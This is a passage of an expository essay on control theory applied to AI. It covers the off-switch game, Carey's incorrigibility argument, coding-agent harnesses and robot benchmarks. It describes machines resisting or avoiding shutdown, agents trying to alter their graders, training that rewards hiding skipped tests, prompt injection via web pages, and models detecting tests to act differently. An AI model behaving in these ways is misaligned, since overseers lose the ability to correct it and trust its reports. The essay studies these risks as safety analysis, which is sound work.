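If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e.$$

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only while $e$ is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the machine does better to act.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, with $p$ at least one half. Acting is then worth $20p - 10$ and waiting is worth $10p - 10e$, so the machine should wait only if

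$$e < 1 - p.$$

With equal stakes, then, the machine should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly argues that a human can be the least reliable part of the process for stopping a machine. The X-15 pilot Michael Adams, for instance, had no warning that he needed to disengage the autopilot. The paper also notes that certified flight-control systems already override pilots in some cases.

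People usually take more care when more is at stake, so a constant error rate is too simple. In the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, someone who chooses wrongly 45% of the time when one unit is at stake does so 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake.

The size of the possible loss also affects whether the machine should defer. If it is 99% sure that an action is worth +10 but would lose 500 if wrong, acting has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Waiting for a human's decision is worth more than that even if the human errs a third of the time. If the loss were only 10, the machine should ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. A machine that accounts for rare disasters therefore has a reason to defer long after it has become confident about ordinary results.

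### Learning what the human wants

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined assistance games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used the paper's title as the name for them. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a preference that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible preferences and updates it as it watches the human.

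The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which goes back to a 1998 paper by Russell. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that optimises a given reward, while the inverse method looks for the reward that someone's behaviour is optimising, as Kalman did for control laws. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with using this method alone. One is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of having coffee itself, instead of getting it for the human. This can't happen in an assistance game, because the robot's objective is always the human's reward.

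The other problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as they would if no robot were watching, which rules out teaching the robot. In one example, a human makes two office items and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no idea of the preference would conclude only that the human prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

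The human's action both changes the state and gives the robot information, as the first driver's steering did for the second driver in Witsenhausen's problem. Problems with several decision-makers who know different things are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because the human's preference is the only thing the robot doesn't also know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the preference can be treated as a hidden part of the state, so the robot needs to remember only its current belief about it. In control terms, this is a partially observable problem in which part of the cost function is unobserved.

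Even with this simplification, realistic games are large. With 1,000 states of the world and 100 possible preferences, there are 100,000 hidden states. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used about ten possible preferences or fewer, in small grid worlds with unrealistic goals. The paper describes a method that handles about $10^{400}$ possible goals, using techniques developed for playing games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward in every such game, unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different are equal.

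A robot that watches a human may also remain uncertain of the human's goal, however well the human acts. Someone who walks to the kitchen may be about to make coffee or tea, and walking there is the best first step towards both. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if an action is optimal for both the true goal and a rival one, seeing it can't make the robot certain of the true goal. This limit doesn't apply if the robot can ask about the goal or the human deliberately takes an action that reveals it.

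### Wrong priors and fading deference

The incentive to wait disappears as the machine becomes certain. If the human never errs, waiting is worth $10(1-p)$ more than acting. The difference is 4 when $p$ is 0.6, 1 when it is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99. If each question takes up human time worth 1, the machine should act without asking once it is more than 90% sure.

A defender of assistance games can reply that this behavior is correct. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the human errs 2% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.7, so the human benefits from being overruled. But this reply depends on the 99% being accurate. Suppose the machine's estimate is 99% when the true figure is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The machine will act, which has a true expected value of 2, even though waiting would have been worth 5.5.

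Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, based his objection on errors of this kind. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one under either preference, so nothing the human does can change the machine's choice. The sign error coincides with the preference that makes the risky action harmful in 5% of cases. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, which outweighs the expected gains from all other cases.

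An off switch doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty machine would give up 54 by obeying. Hard-wiring the switch lets the human order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty machine can choose a route on which nobody gets a chance to press the switch. Carey also considered rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes a sound machine shut down when it should be working. A reward that exactly compensates the machine leaves it indifferent to being shut down, and it will then avoid the switch for the slightest gain, such as the chance to reuse the switch's parts.

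Carey's main point is that people need an off switch precisely when their other precautions have failed, and the machine's beliefs about human preferences are one of those precautions. If the machine's prior excludes the human's true preferences, it can't learn that those beliefs are wrong. Doyle's LQG controller had the same weakness, because its filter could not detect errors in its model of the plant. Carey's objection seems right about the theorems, which assume a correct prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the effects of a wrong model among the questions for future work.

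One possible remedy is to make the machine act as though it were never more than 90% sure, so that it defers to anyone who errs less than 10% of the time. With a human who errs 5% of the time, this loses 0.4 per decision if the machine is really right 99% of the time, and gains 3.5 if it is right only 60% of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* similarly finds that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Capping the machine's confidence would not have fixed Carey's sign error, because there the machine is wrong about the value of the outcome, not only too confident about its probability.

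A hard-wired switch and uncertainty about the objective therefore protect against different failures. The switch works even when the machine's prior is wrong, as long as the machine can't bypass it. If the prior is roughly right, uncertainty removes much of the machine's reason to bypass the switch. Neither protects against a machine that has a wrong prior and can bypass its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human is the only source of information about the objective in their game. With another source, a machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide.

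### What makes a device bounded

*The Off-Switch Game* also reports the opposing view, that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to protect itself. Experience with controllers supports this view. A thermostat set too high overheats the room until someone turns the dial, and regulators do not prevent people from changing their cost functions. In most of control engineering, a fixed objective does not lead a device to resist correction or shutdown, because the device is too limited to do so.

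These devices are bounded by the limited effects of their actions, not by a lack of intelligence. A program may play Go better than any human, but if it can only output moves on a board, it can't stop anyone from closing it. Having few actions doesn't guarantee that their effects are limited. A social media program may only choose which item a user sees next, but Russell argues that such programs learn to get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable. His essay supports this only with a magazine article that he co-wrote, so the example illustrates a possible mechanism but is weak evidence that it occurs. If he is right, though, a machine with very few actions can change the people whose behaviour is supposed to correct it.

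A device can also learn to avoid its off switch without having a model of it. If people often switch off a robot vacuum cleaner in the hall, and it loses reward each time, it may learn by trial and error to stay out of the hall. Designers can prevent some of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that certain learning methods can find the same policy they would have found without interruptions, as long as the interruptions are not too frequent.

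A person also needs enough time to use an off switch. The X-15's autopilot did not prevent its pilot from disengaging it, but the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the final oscillation began.

A fixed objective is harmless only if the device pursuing it is bounded in two ways. Nothing the device can do, whether by planning or by trial and error, may weaken people's ability to notice a fault and to stop or retune the device. The damage it can do before they act must also be small enough to accept. A room thermostat meets both conditions. The models in *OWE-Bench* could run commands, and some tried to alter the software that graded them. They stayed within bounds because those attempts failed and reviewers read every trial.

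## Language-model agents: feedback in an open-ended task

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. On its own it can't open a file or run a program. A language-model agent combines the model with software that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The models in *OWE-Bench* worked this way, as coding agents generally do.

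### One repair as a loop

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program gives the year 2000 only 365 days. The agent's context, the text that the model reads before each action, starts with this request and some standing instructions. The model writes a command to search the files, and the result shows a rule that counts a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. The model adds a test for the year 2000, deletes the exception for 100 and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but an older one fails because 1900 now has 366 days. After reading this result, the model changes the rule so that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. All the tests pass, and the agent stops.

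This is feedback, because the agent's own edit caused the failure it then corrected. If it had stopped after the first edit without running the tests, it would have been acting in open loop and left the program wrong about 1900.

| Control term | In the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Plant | The files, the computer that runs them, and any websites the agent uses |
| Action | A command, such as an edit or a test run |
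| Measurement | The text that comes back, such as a test failure |
| Controller's memory | The context, and any notes saved outside it |
| Policy | The model, which gives a probability for each next action |
| Path from measurement to next action | The surrounding software |
| Objective | The user's request |

The context records what the agent has seen and done. It can be out of date, for instance if another programmer has changed a file since the agent read it. The state of the whole loop therefore includes both the context and the files. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed during the repair, so the agent acts differently after the failed test only because its context has changed.

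An agent's context has a limited length, so on a long task the software has to drop or summarise the older parts. The agent's later decisions then rest on different information from its earlier ones, which is the difficulty Witsenhausen's two drivers had. A note such as "the test for 1900 is correct" passes information to a later step, as the first driver's steering did to the second driver.

### Is the controller the model or the software?

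Programmers call the software around the model a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness is the controller and the model is an open-loop part inside it, since the model receives only what the harness puts into the context. They call the control loop stable if its expected distance from the goal never rises from one step to the next. They define context drift as how far the context has moved from the information it started with, and control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction.

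The experiment paired three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed the context and retried failed commands. The full one also checked every step, looked for repeated actions and could return to any of the last ten saved states. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

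| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in the scores as changing the model. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public ranking and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so a large ratio is unsurprising. They also count six cases in which two models swapped ranks when the harness changed. Three of these depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

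A better harness helped every model in the experiment, by between 8.5 and 13 points. Zhang and colleagues did not measure stability, drift or lag, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them explains the gain. Their definition also counts lag only from when the harness detects a fault, so an agent may build on an undetected faulty edit for hours without adding to the lag.

The claim that error recovery belongs to the harness, not the model, seems too strong. The harness delivered the failure message about 1900, but the model had to work out the rule about 400. In control theory, stability is a property of the whole loop. Whether Jenkin's governor hunted depended on the engine's inertia, the friction on the wheel and the gains, so nobody could have predicted it by examining only the linkage.

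### Agents that change their own controllers

A coding agent may switch methods halfway through a task, call a new tool or revise its plan. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) describe such changes with one dynamical model. Its variables include the plant, the agent's memory, the outputs of its tools, the settings of its controller and a description of its goal. They define agency as the authority to change the controller while it runs, and distinguish five levels. At the lowest level, the controller follows a fixed rule. The higher levels add, in order, the ability to adapt settings, choose among ready-made controllers, rearrange the components and revise the goal.

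Switching between two methods that each work alone can cause instability. Suppose a program has faults in its front end and its back end. One repair method clears all the front-end faults but turns each back-end fault into two front-end faults. The other method does the reverse. Either method, used twice in a row, removes every fault. But if the program starts with one back-end fault and an agent alternates between the methods, beginning with the first, the program will have 2 faults, then 4, then 8.

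Eslami and Yu prove that an agent can switch safely if it does so rarely enough. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which a measure of deviation shrinks while one controller stays in charge, and let $\nu$ be the largest factor by which a switch can raise that measure. Adaptation and delay reduce the rate by $a$ and $d$. If the controllers are all that the agent switches, and its goal stays fixed, the average time between switches must satisfy

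$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - a - d}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second and $\nu = 2$, the agent must wait an average of 1.4 seconds between switches. If adaptation reduces the rate by 0.2, the wait rises to 2.3 seconds, and if delay reduces it by another 0.2, the wait rises to 6.9 seconds. Once the combined reduction reaches 0.5, the theorem no longer provides a guarantee, however rarely the agent switches.

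In a simulation of a plant with two variables, Eslami and Yu calculated a limit of 1.30 seconds, and the plant became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. The theorem's prediction was close, but the system was a small set of equations with no language model. Applying the theorem to a coding agent would require finding a measure of deviation that shrinks under each method and bounding how much each switch can raise it. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such assumptions may be hard to verify for language models. The theorem also assumes that the goal is a list of numbers that settles at a fixed value, and the proof doesn't account for ambiguity in people's instructions to the agent.

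Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, makes a broader proposal. He argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and wants researchers to state which layer each safety measure acts on and how it affects the others. His worked example treats a model's weights $w_t$ as the state, training updates $u_t$ as the actions and a safety score $y_t$ as the measurement:

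$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. With a quadratic cost, this is an LQG problem, and the Kalman filter and linear regulator solve it.

Engineers can read every weight of their own model from a file, but they don't know how the weights produce behaviour. The example avoids this difficulty by treating that relationship as a known list $c$. A single score also can't determine many weights. If the score is the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. If training noise affects every weight, the filter's uncertainty about the difference between the two weights grows at every step and never reaches the steady value that the example uses.

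### Slow supervisors above fast controllers

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems that connect language models to physical equipment. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that chooses set points, limits or modes every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof acts many times a second. They match each weakness of the model to a problem that control engineers already study. The model's response time is a delay, a failed request is a lost message, and a hallucination (a confident but false output) is a disturbance.

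If each unit of error in the controller's settings changes its action by at most a fixed amount, then a bounded error by the model has a bounded effect on the plant. Suppose a language model chooses where in the lane a car should drive, and a fast controller with integral action holds it there. If the model's choice is off by at most 5 cm, the car settles within 5 cm of the right place. But if the model confuses two lanes, its choice may be off by 350 cm, and the controller will hold the car in the path of oncoming traffic. The stability proof is still correct, because it concerns only whether the car stays at its set point.

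Du and Chan call their argument a template and not a theorem. They write that the model's error is "neither small nor well-characterized", so designers generally cannot assume a bound on it. Designers can instead put a filter between the model and the controller that rejects any set point outside the correct lane. This works if the designer can describe the dangerous settings in advance.

At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested the supervisor's role in *Claude plays robotics*. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, while the models could give one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The team therefore paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. Even so, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, and models that moved a robot arm directly finished at most 5.5% of their tasks. Delay was therefore not the only obstacle,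 although *Robot-Use Agents* lists slow thinking and internet delays among the main limits on such systems.

The models did much better when they supervised a policy that had learned to move the arm, and the strongest models already helped on tasks that the policy could not do alone. Overall, however, the combination did worse than the policy alone, because the models sometimes overrode good actions. A supervisor can therefore make a competent controller perform worse, and a proof that covers only the fast loop would not reveal this.

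### Driving a humanoid

Language models had more success with a humanoid in a November 2026 test of ten household and industrial tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how they controlled a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Because the model's weights did not change, practice could improve these later attempts only through the saved notes and code.

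The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Thirty of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from three tasks it never failed at: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The models did best on tasks where they could work out the answer and then make a few precise movements, and worst with loose or awkward objects.

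Progress has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places on its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the best system in August 2026 succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the tasks. Three months later the figure was 43%. Playground also found that the robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

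None of the control-theoretic papers predicted results like these. The supervisor design broadly fits the July tests, since the models did better with a trained policy beneath them. But no theorem gave a testable number for a real agent, such as the delay at which it would start to fail. Maxwell's inequality gave a definite limit for a governor whose inertia, friction and gains were known, but nobody yet knows what the corresponding quantities are for a language-model agent.

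### How far is the agent from its goal?

A room at 18 degrees is 2 degrees from a set point of 20, and the controller uses the sign of the error to choose heating over cooling. The calendar program has no such scale for measuring error. The number of failing tests was one both before and after the agent's first edit, so by that count the agent had made no progress, although it had fixed the reported bug and uncovered the reason for the old exception. A large improvement to a program may break fifty tests before it fixes them. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, such a run would count as unstable unless somebody supplied a better measure of distance.

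A small change to a program can also have a large effect, since changing one character can stop the whole program from running. Turning a steering wheel slightly further moves the car only slightly further, so an engineer can express a safety margin as a factor or an angle. It isn't clear how to define such a margin for a coding agent, or what it would mean to make its edits 10% stronger.

People could write down a usable standard for the robot tasks. One task required the robot to pour at least 150 ml of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. A request to make a program easier to maintain has no comparable standard, and two experienced programmers may disagree about whether the agent has succeeded.

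Feedback still reduces errors when the measurements are incomplete. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps. It has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. If checks lead it to repair nine out of ten mistakes as they occur, the chance of finishing with no remaining mistake is about 90%. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may base both the program and its tests on the same misunderstanding, and every test will then pass. A bound on errors would have to cover such cases.

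Du and Chan describe one partial remedy, conformal prediction. The designer uses examples with known right answers to set how uncertain the model may be before it must ask a person. This can guarantee a chosen success rate on average if new cases resemble the old ones, but there is little reason to expect that in an open-ended task.

### Objectives learned from preferences

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its instructions, because developers also train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to make the first model produce such answers. The paper calls this a control loop in which the language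 model is the plant, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller.

The usual reward model gives each answer a number $r$ and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. Adding 100 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine only differences in reward. Developers can learn from them that A is better than B, but not whether either answer is good enough, so in this sense the feedback has no set point.

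Training usually also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best new policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Kappen and colleagues' control problems have solutions of the same form, with cost in place of reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the higher-reward answer becomes $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as the other.

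This is a closer match to control theory than the general comparison with a loop, but the loop operates during training. When the agent later repairs the calendar program, nobody compares pairs of its answers, and the reward model is usually not used. The LQG regulator also runs without evaluating its cost function, using a gain calculated beforehand, but an engineer can prove which cost that gain minimises. After training on preferences, a developer knows what the training rewarded, but not what the model will pursue in a situation unlike any in its training.

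The feedback also depends on what people notice. If they prefer reports that sound complete, training may reward an agent for not mentioning that it skipped some tests, which is another case of a misspecified reward. The instruction "Fix the bug" leaves open whether the agent may change the tests, install new software or ask a question. How the agent fills these gaps depends largely on its training, which other people's earlier judgments have shaped.

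### New actions

Solving Bellman's equation gives the best action from a given set. One can define such a set for a language model because its vocabulary of text pieces is fixed, but a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces allows $10^{5000}$ texts that are 1,000 pieces long. The best text depends on what each one does when a computer runs it, and no designer has listed the possible results.

The robot tests show how useful this freedom can be. The models in Berman and colleagues' study were too slow to balance a four-legged robot by sending each command themselves. Several instead wrote their own controller, a short Python program that read the sensors and set the forces many times a second. The best of these programs kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

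The same freedom makes it harder to show that an agent is bounded. A thermostat can only open or close a contact, so a designer can check that it can't stop someone from turning the dial. For an agent that writes programs, the designer has to restrict what any program can reach, for example by blocking access to the internet or to other people's files. This restriction resembles a mechanical stop that limits how far a valve can open. The designer doesn't need to predict the agent's plan, but the restriction fails if the designer has overlooked a way around it.

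### The agent inside its own plant

Control diagrams show the controller and the plant as separate boxes. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that this separation hides several basic problems. They compare a person playing a video game with an agent that lives inside its world. The player is outside the game, affects it only through the buttons and can in principle have a complete model of it. An embedded agent is made of the same material as everything else, is smaller than the world it has to understand, and can change itself or be damaged.

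The agent's model of the world must be incomplete, because the world includes the agent's own memory. A memory of $n$ bits can be in $2^n$ states. A world that contains this memory and one extra switch can be in $2^{n+1}$ states, so the memory can't represent each of them differently. A belief state, which assigns a probability to each of them, would need even more memory. The agent's simplified model may therefore leave out something important about the agent itself.

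Comparing actions is also harder for an agent that can reason about its own program. An ordinary controller can use its model to calculate the result of any action, because the model doesn't specify which action the controller will choose. Suppose an agent has an exact description of its own program and must choose between 5 and 10 dollars. If it could prove that it will take the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get nothing" would be true in formal logic, because the "if" part is false. Demski and Garrabrant show how such reasoning can lead the agent to take the 5 for no good reason. This is a problem for theories of ideal agents, but current language models have no exact description of themselves from which to prove what they will do.

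Other effects of embedding already arise in practice, though not in Watt's governor, whose linkage the steam can't alter. A coding agent's notes, its settings and the tests used to judge it may be files on the computer where it works. An agent that deletes old files to free space may delete its own notes. A web page it reads may contain an attacker's instructions, which enter the same context as the user's request.

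No physical controller is completely separate from its plant. Electrical noise from an experiment on board the X-15 reached the autopilot and lowered its gains. Engineers usually shield the controller from such interference, and designers of agents can keep notes and tests where the agent can't change them. But a useful coding agent often needs permission to edit tests or install software, so the designer can't always maintain the separation that the control diagram assumes.

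### When the agent suspects a test

Engineers test a controller because they expect it to respond in the same way to the same measurements later. The test can mislead them if the controller can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

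Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately. A language model may be able to distinguish tests from real use without such a rule, because its training data includes a great deal of text about AI testing and it may detect signs that a scenario is artificial. Models' written reasoning sometimes includes statements that the scenario may be a test. These statements don't prove that the models would act differently in real use, but they make test results weaker evidence of how the models would act there.

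If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a serious failure, and it behaves the same way everywhere, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. But if it suspected a test in 270 of those runs, and behaves differently when it doesn't suspect one, only the other 30 runs are evidence about its unsuspecting behaviour. Those 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. More runs of the same kind would help slowly, or not at all if the agent always recognised the test.

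A stability margin measured in a simulator is open to the same doubt. Developers can make tests more realistic or replay tasks from actual use, but they also need to monitor the agent while it works. An agent that mistakes real work for a simulation can also be dangerous, because it may be careless about damage it believes is imaginary.

### Using the concepts without the theorems

Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and irregular for control theory. He replies that stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful guidance or bounds. The claim about guidance is more convincing, because robust control gives a bound only after the designer has stated how large the errors may be, and Du and Chan explain why nobody can yet do this for a language model in general. Perrier also suggests guarding against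 a badly specified objective by designing for the worst case among several, but this protects only against mistakes the designer has anticipated.

Eslami and Yu prove that, in their model, a gap like the thermostat's ensures a minimum time between an agent's switches. A designer of coding agents can use the idea as guidance without the proof, by requiring the agent to try a method a second time before abandoning it. In the example with front-end and back-end faults, this rule would have removed every fault.

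Programmers were saving earlier versions and retrying failed commands long before anyone described an agent as a controller, so better harnesses are not due to control theory alone. Control theory may be more useful for suggesting what to measure. Zhang and colleagues propose recording how often an agent recovers within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps of a detected fault, and how much of the relevant information remains in its context. A designer could also delay each test result by one step, then two, then three, to find the delay at which the agent starts to fail. If a model of the loop predicted that delay for an agent it had not been fitted to, the comparison with Maxwell's governors would be much stronger.
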